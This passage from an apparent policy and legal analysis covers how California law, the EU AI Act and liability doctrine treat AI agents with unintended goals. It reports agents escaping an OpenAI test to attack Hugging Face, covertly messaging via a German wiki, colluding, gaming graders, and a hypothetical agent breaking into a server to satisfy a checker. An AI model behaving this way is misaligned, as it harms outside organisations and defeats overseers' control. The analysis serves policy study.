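According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants SB 53 to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models cannot circumvent a company's internal controls.

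This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. Because it describes an observable act, it would also remove the need for an injury or a finding about the model's motives. But it would leave out Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no hacking. It might also leave out the agents' use of OpenAI's own software service as a message board, because OpenAI's definition concerns harm to other organisations. Developers would also have to report what they found, since monitoring alone would not inform the state.

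OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers questioned company executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California would still need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

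The legislators who wrote the three state laws have also asked companies to act without waiting for legislation. In September, Wiener, New York's Alex Bores and Illinois's Daniel Didech called for a jointly negotiated agreement on the pace of AI development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the agreement should not replace government action.

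### The case against wider reporting duties

One objection is that wider duties would protect large companies from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argues that monitoring during development requires staff, technology and internal committees that newer companies may struggle to afford, and that the expense could become a "moat" around established developers. He accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements, telling Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs.

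For now, this objection has limited force in California. SB 53 applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the law's duties start at $500 million in revenue. The objection would become stronger if legislators lowered those thresholds, which they might want to do as smaller companies' models become more dangerous.

Others defend the law's narrowness in principle. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave developers room to experiment, which rigid technical requirements or approval before release would not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers required transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These are good arguments against telling developers how to train their models, but they are weaker against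 requiring a report when a model breaks into another company's systems, because developers can file a report without changing their technical methods.

A more practical difficulty is that agents fail often, so a duty to report every unexpected action would overwhelm the emergency office with minor cases. Developers might also keep fewer internal notes if those notes could become evidence against them. California could reduce both problems by limiting the duty to clear events, such as a model entering an outside system without permission or disabling its own monitoring, and by keeping the first report short and confidential. Developers would still have to detect the event, which OpenAI failed to do for days in July.

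### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to act. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation led him to sue the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

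The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office is based on two older and much broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires 50 casualties, and SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so OpenAI cannot defend itself simply by showing that it had no incident to report.

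Bonta's case rests on decisions that people made. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments. Under this theory, the state does not have to explain how the agents acquired their tendency to cheat.

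According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

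No court has yet tested these allegations, and the complaint's phrase "lost control" may cover anything from a brief escape to an attack on another company. Still, the figure suggests that the July intrusion was one of many incidents, most of which probably fell well below SB 53's thresholds.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance, to give up any profits from the violations and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would come to

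80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation and trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The order to change its practices could matter far more. It could set binding conditions for testing unreleased models, which SB 53 leaves to each developer's own framework.

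## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

European Union law already requires some of what Bonta wants a California court to order. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. Lawyers disagree about whether that duty covers a model that the developer never releases.

The Act has two main sets of rules for risky AI. The rules for high-risk systems apply based on a system's intended purpose, while those for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply based on the model's capabilities. Deliberately built agents fit the first set fairly well. Emergent goal-directedness is easier to bring under the second, because a model's capabilities do not depend on what anyone intended.

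### Intended purpose and model capability

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider is a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk purposes include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking students' work. A company that sells an agent for one of these purposes must manage the agent's risks, keep logs and enable a person to oversee it.

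Classifying systems by their intended purpose suits a deliberately built agent, because a regulator can find the purpose in the company's own documents. The Act also covers customers who change the purpose. OpenAI advertises Dots for jobs such as scheduling meetings, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If an employer set a dot to rank job applicants, Article 25 would give the employer the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

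But suppose the employer asked the dot only to arrange interviews, and it began ranking applicants because that made scheduling easier. Nobody's intention would have changed, so it would be hard to argue that the dot had become a high-risk system. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, but this duty covers only behaviour they could have foreseen.

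A general-purpose model falls under the stricter rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement on the EU's safety code, the experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the stricter rules.

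Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply even if the provider never meant the model to do harm.

### Explicit and implicit objectives

Like SB 53's, the Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that produce outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the phrase in guidelines in February 2025. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, for example as a reward for the system to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that can be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its surroundings.

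On this reading, the maze agent that learned to head for red things had an explicit objective, earning reward, and an implicit one, reaching something red. The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is what people will use it for and in what setting. A system whose objectives differ from its intended purpose still falls under the Act.

The definition therefore stops a company from arguing that a system with an unplanned goal is not legally an AI system. But an emergent goal does not trigger any duty by itself, because such a system becomes high-risk only through its purpose, and a model comes under Article 55 only through its capabilities.

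### Loss of control in the code of practice

Article 55 is short and general, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice that explains how to comply. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
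- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while X has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which makes Muse, has not signed. It must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it can show compliance another way.

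The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it mentions include misalignment with human intentions, deception, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Signatories have to consider these dangers whether or not anyone designed the model's goals.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must consider more than a model's capabilities when identifying possible sources of risk. The code separately lists *propensities*, a model's tendencies, and *affordances*, the conditions in which it runs. Propensities include pursuing goals in harmful ways, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems and disregarding the law. Affordances include access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the security of the surrounding computers.

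All three kinds of source contributed to the July intrusion: the models' skill at hacking, their tendencies to cheat and collude, and the flawed service that let them reach the internet. A developer that followed the code carefully would have considered each one.

Propensities matter less when a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under the code, signatories define risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A signatory that used only capabilities would put both copies of the late o3 checkpoint in the same tier, although one broke its promise far more often than the other.

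One reason for this preference is that developers can measure skills more reliably than propensities. Another is that a dangerous capability remains dangerous if the tendency to misuse it appears later. But as a result, the code asks developers to look for emergent goals and then lets them leave their findings out of the tiers used to decide on release.

### What signatories must test, and when

A signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. The analysis includes evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, which the signatory uses to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process.

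The code requires testers in these evaluations to draw out the model's full ability and guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. Independent outside evaluators must also take part. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions: a signatory can go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Judging similarity partly by benchmark scores risks missing emergent behaviour, because models with similar abilities can have acquired different habits in training.

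Signatories must carry out the full process before a model reaches the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as applying to each major decision, such as releasing a new model or starting a large training run. During development, signatories also run lighter evaluations at points they define, for example after a certain amount of computing or when a model gains new tools. They must keep assessing their most capable models after release.

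These earlier evaluations could have caught the growing tendency to please graders that Højmark and colleagues found in successive o3 checkpoints. That would have depended on the developer, which chooses when to test and much of what to test. The code is also unclear about models that the developer never intends to release.

### The July intrusion and Article 2(8)

OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 55's duties apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.

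Küsters concludes from these rules in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting regime. The Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell goes further, saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The argument does not cover the whole incident. OpenAI's customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents. If OpenAI offered that model in the EU, the test came after its release, and Article 55 already applied to it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

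For the research model, the Commission has to find another way around the exemption, and the Act offers several possibilities. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's introductory text gives some support for counting internal use, but excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's test probably fitted that exception until the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

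By October the Commission was relying on the escape to justify enforcing the Act. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed official said in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

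Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's wording supports his view, because it defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use in the EU "for its intended purpose", and nobody intended these agents to enter Hugging Face. A dispute about general-purpose models can therefore depend on what someone intended, even though the duties for these models are supposed to depend on capability.

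The Commission's reading would serve the Act's aims better, but a court would have to accept that a company can place a model on the market by accident. The Commission would probably not rest its first major case on that argument alone when it could make a simpler one about GPT-5.6 Sol, which has been released.

### The German wiki

In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. They used it to pass messages to one another, much as other agents used OpenAI's internal software service. The agents left about 18,000 messages over two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of agents had allegedly ignored their instructions.

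Outside researchers discovered the takeover and made it public in early September. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report from the company, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's leaders had known about the case for weeks before they discussed it publicly.

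The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for this, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI's late discovery would not by itself breach them, but going weeks without reporting after its leaders knew might.

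| Kind of incident in the code | Deadline for the first report | Does the wiki case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Doubtful: anyone could edit the site, and the agents stole nothing |
| Death of a person | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Doubtful: nobody has shown measurable harm |

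None of these categories clearly fits. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may have reported voluntarily. It is unclear whether the agents ran on a released model, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed whether the exemption for testing applies.

The wiki case is a nearly pure example of emergent goal-directedness. For two months, thousands of agents kept up a project that, as far as anyone has reported, no person had given them, and they caused no obvious damage. European rules have the same weakness here as SB 53, because they mostly define an incident by its harm. The code covers hacking better, since it counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

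Under that category, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by 25 July. Like New York's deadline, this one would have given the authorities an official account but would not have brought the news sooner. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

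Under the code, a company's first report on a serious incident describes the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, must also analyse the root cause and include any related patterns, such as near misses. For emergent behaviour, the near misses may be the most valuable part, because they can show that a tendency existed before it caused harm. But the company has to supply them only once an incident is serious enough to report.

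Someone must also notice the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki messages because the agents had left them on a public site, but nobody outside OpenAI could have found the message board this way because it was inside the company's network.

### For and against the research exemption

In Recital 25 of the Act, the legislature explains that the exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Without the exemption, a university that trained a model to study deception would have to follow rules written for products. It also covers companies' research on future products, but the Act will apply once those products reach the market.

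Safety research is another reason to keep release as the trigger for regulation. Betley and colleagues deliberately made models misaligned, and Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a grader. If each such experiment created regulatory duties, companies and universities might do fewer of them, and developers might avoid the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous tendency. Lawyers can also argue that release gives more legal certainty, because a company can tell when it has released a model much more easily than when an internal test has become risky enough to regulate.

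Critics reply that the exemption covers the tests that most need supervision. Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding capability evaluations before release, when a model may be powerful and its safeguards incomplete. OpenAI's ExploitGym run was such an evaluation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk appears once the developer has access to the technology, before any public launch.

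Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, warns against letting the exemption become a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment. Lagodinsky thinks the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models but says legislators would need to update it if the exemption turned out to cover escapes. He also thinks the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately would leave companies with too much uncertainty.

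The defence is convincing for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, but the critics have a good case when an agent enters another company's servers. Requiring someone to report such an intrusion would not take away scientific freedom or prevent model testing. Küsters compares AI unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones. These investigations do not stop manufacturers from testing aircraft.

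A similar rule for AI could leave experiments exempt while requiring developers to contain them and to report any escape that affects outsiders. Küsters suggests that the Commission could use the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify the reporting of such incidents. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but it could not extend a legal duty to activity the Act excludes.

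### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the largest developers could be fined far more than SB 53 allows.

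Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as Regnier reminded companies on 11 September. Scannell told MLex that the Office could do no more than impose fines and could not restrict models, but the Commission disagrees. Scannell is right that a ban does little once people can download a model from the internet. A recall also would not have helped with OpenAI's research model, which was never on sale.

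For unreleased models, the Commission's power to request information matters more. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission left out some developers it had already held close discussions with.

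OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents about their summer incidents. The Commission found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Anthropic's case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's questions about security include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. It is also asking about outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

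These questions are relevant to both pathways because a secure test environment limits an agent built to attack as well as one that starts attacking unprompted. The Commission had not announced a finding against either company when it sent the requests, and a company can still dispute whether the Act covers its testing. But a provider can be fined just for giving incomplete answers.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the Office employs 145 people, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In the months before August, the Office also struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, advises the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

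It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and the difficulty of monitoring models. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that many incidents may go unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. If they are right about the drift, the Act's use of capability is a reasonable way to select the models most likely to develop unintended goals. The same day, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

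### What the 2026 amendments postponed

While the Commission gained these powers over models, the EU delayed many of the rules that depend on intended purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its introduction. It postponed most obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028.

The delay affects the part of the Act best suited to deliberately built agents. A company selling an agent that screens job applicants will have more time before it must meet the Act's requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight. Uncertainty about emergent goals cannot justify the delay, because employers already use these agents and the companies that make them know what they are for.

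Some rules for agents did begin on 2 August. Providers must now make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That should change the practice of many products in the AI Agent Index, most of which had no documented policy of telling people this by default.

The amendments also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission originally proposed that the Office supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include OpenAI's dots. A single regulator could then examine both the permissions OpenAI gives a dot and the tendencies of the model that runs it, instead of national authorities supervising the product while the AI Office supervises the model.

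## Liability when no human chose the harmful act

The AI Act and SB 53 let governments fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate someone whose data an agent destroyed. That person has to sue. Most lawsuits and prosecutions depend on what a human knew, chose or intended, so if an agent acts on a goal nobody gave it, the victim could have no one to hold responsible.

This matters more in the United States because the Trump administration prefers liability law to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in that law, especially for companies that develop models.

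### One loss, two versions

Suppose a retailer uses an agent built on another company's model, and the agent destroys a supplier's product records, which cost $10 million to recreate. This could happen in two ways.

In *the clean-up*, the retailer has allowed the agent to delete outdated files from storage shared with the supplier. The agent deletes the only copy of the records because nobody has opened them for years. The retailer chose both the goal and the permissions.

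In *the break-in*, the retailer asks the agent only to correct a stock report. An automated checker counts the remaining errors by comparing the report with the supplier's records. Training has left the model with an unintended tendency to seek high scores. The agent finds a password for the supplier's server and deletes the records, so the checker has nothing to compare the report with and reports no errors.

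Under current American law, the supplier's prospects would probably be as follows.

| Legal route | The clean-up | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Good claim against the retailer | Depends on how broadly the court describes the risk |
| Defective product | Possible claim against the developer | Possible claim against the developer, but hard to prove |
| Employer-style liability | By analogy, points to the retailer | By analogy, may release the retailer |
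| Abnormally dangerous activity | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Criminal law | No crime | A person who did this would be guilty, but here probably nobody is |

### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win a negligence claim, the supplier must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American courts sometimes work out what reasonable care requires with the *Hand formula*, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A company owes a precaution if

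B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

The clean-up is a fairly easy case, because the retailer could hardly deny that it should have taken more care. Agents sometimes delete the wrong files, OpenAI warns administrators about data loss, and a backup costs little. A court might still reduce the award because the supplier had kept only one copy.

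In the break-in, the answer depends on P. Suppose the retailer could have spent $100,000 on a barrier that confined the agent to approved servers. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| How the court describes the risk | P | P × L | Does the retailer owe the $100,000 precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned agent destroys someone's data | 2% | $200,000 | Yes |
| An agent finds this password and deletes these records to satisfy this checker | 0.01% | $1,000 | No |

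The retailer owes the precaution only if P is above 1%, so liability depends on the choice of description. Both figures can be true of the same agent. If it has 200 ways of causing such a loss, each with a 0.01% chance, the total chance is about 2%. A retailer that considered each way separately would never pay for the barrier, even though the barrier would block all of them.

P should therefore cover every loss that the precaution would prevent. The 2% figure applies to a barrier around the agent, and the 0.01% figure to a repair that only removed this one password. If the barrier stopped only 40% of the losses, it would save an expected $80,000, and the retailer would have no duty to install it.

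Existing safeguards also affect this calculation. OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the July intrusion suggested that a product's harness and instructions can cut attacks on outside systems by more than 99%. In this example, a 99% cut would leave a risk of 0.02% and an expected loss of $2,000, which is too little to justify spending another $100,000. A retailer that kept such safeguards on would have a much better defence than one that removed them.

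Two cases from the 1960s show how much liability depends on how the harm is described. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords found for the boy because a lamp can obviously burn a child. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil caught fire. The judges found that pollution was foreseeable but fire was not, so the shipowner did not have to pay for the fire damage.

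The legal scholar Anat Lior favours the broad description for AI. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that some scholars, including Lior, think alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if no one can foresee a particular failure. On this view, the supplier need only show that agents sometimes pursue unintended goals destructively, and the court would use the 2% figure.

Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but objects that it does not show how to divide the blame. In the break-in, the retailer could have restricted the agent's access and the developer could have trained the model differently. Both could have foreseen this kind of failure, and each can argue that the other was better placed to prevent it. Yao's objection is a reason to expect long trials, but it does not defeat the supplier's claim, because courts can already split damages between careless parties.

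### How published incidents change what a company ought to know

Negligence law covers dangers that a company ought to have known about as well as those it did know about. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that deployers ought to know that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible things, because there are published cases of it. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk, and a company cannot use it as an excuse. The paper applies the same reasoning to directors whose staff use agents without approval, because directors have a duty to find out what is happening in their company.

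A retailer whose agent entered someone else's server would have had a stronger defence in 2024 than it would now. After the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, it would have to explain why it thought its agent could not do this. It might reply that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested by OpenAI without the safeguards of a commercial product.

That reply is weaker because ordinary users have had trouble with agents too. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Its operator had reportedly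 given it broad freedom and had not read the post before it was published. Neither agent destroyed data, so a court would still have to decide whether these incidents were similar enough to count as a warning.

California uses unpredictability in much the same way in its lawsuit against OpenAI, although it is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and that the company deliberately removes safeguards during experiments and training.

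OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may help OpenAI argue that it was as careful as its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Following common practice is not a complete defence in negligence either. In 1932, Judge Hand ruled that tugboats should have carried working radios even though most of the industry did without them.

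If publicity makes a danger foreseeable, companies that use agents can be protected when developers don't disclose incidents. If California's complaint is right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it knew about, and a retailer could have learned only from the disclosed incidents. The undisclosed ones would help the supplier's case only against OpenAI, and only if the supplier could obtain the records.

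### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies whether or not anyone designed the system's goal.

However, it does not make anyone automatically liable, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the break-in, the retailer could not argue that "the agent did it by itself", but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent correcting a report to break into a server. The supplier would still have to persuade the court to use the broad description of the risk.

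### Defective products

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even to someone who never bought it, which would let the supplier sue the model's developer. In the clean-up, the supplier might argue that the agent should have asked for approval before deleting data that had no other copy. In the break-in, it might argue that the developer should have trained the model not to seek high scores by any means, or should have stopped it from using passwords it came across.

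Calling this strict liability is a little misleading in the United States. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential statement of American law, treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced its *foreseeable* risks, so the developer could raise much the same argument as in a negligence case. The supplier would also need to show that a better design existed, which would be easy for an approval step but hard for a training method, since researchers only partly understand how models acquire unintended goals.

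The Restatement also defines products mainly as "tangible personal property", as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*, and software is not tangible. Courts have started to allow product liability claims over software anyway. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI go forward. The state of Florida also alleges breaches of product liability law in its lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

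Product liability generally concerns things that a company has sold or supplied, so it would be a poor fit for an unreleased model such as the one behind most of the July intrusion.

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim against AI companies, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

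The bill would settle the argument over software. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that it covers any software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions or help people make them. The Senate Judiciary Committee says that victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That would help when an agent deletes something and nobody notices for months.

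Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but they could ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer was available and solvent. This arrangement suits the break-in, where the tendency came from the developer's training. It suits the clean-up less well, because the retailer made the main mistake by granting permission to delete shared files, and a court might not consider that misuse. The supplier could still sue the retailer for negligence in a state court, because the bill would override state law only where they conflict.

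#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and does not require the victim to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either point once the victim shows that it is likely.

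Article 7(2) requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release, as Blycha and colleagues note. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is the clearest rule in Europe or the United States for emergent goal-directedness, because a developer cannot avoid liability just by showing that nobody chose the goal. The new rules also cover an agent already on sale once an update or its own learning substantially changes it.

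Developers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while it remained under their control. Member states can, within limits, remove this defence.

The defence depends on whether science could have discovered the defect, not on what the company knew. Højmark and colleagues have published a method for measuring whether a model seeks reward, so a developer in 2027 would struggle to argue that nobody could have detected the tendency behind the break-in. A company that can update its model over the internet may also keep control of it for years, during which new research could make more defects discoverable. The defence would be stronger if the model had an unusual goal that no existing test measures.

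The supplier in this example would get nothing from the directive, though, in either version, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover data that people use for professional purposes. If the agent had destroyed a family's photographs instead, the family could claim.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped businesses harmed by AI systems prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European supplier would therefore have to rely on national negligence law and face the same dispute about foreseeability as an American one.

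### Treating the agent like an employee

Employers have to pay for harm that their employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent cannot legally be an employee because it is not a legal person. But companies cannot treat it as an independent party either. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

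Yao draws on the rules for employees and contractors to propose that liability should depend on how the person and the AI system interact. If the person controls every step, the system is just a tool and ordinary product law applies. If a professional follows an AI system's advice, fault depends partly on whether the system made its uncertainty clear. For example, a lawyer who ignored a warning to check citations would bear most of the blame for filing invented ones.

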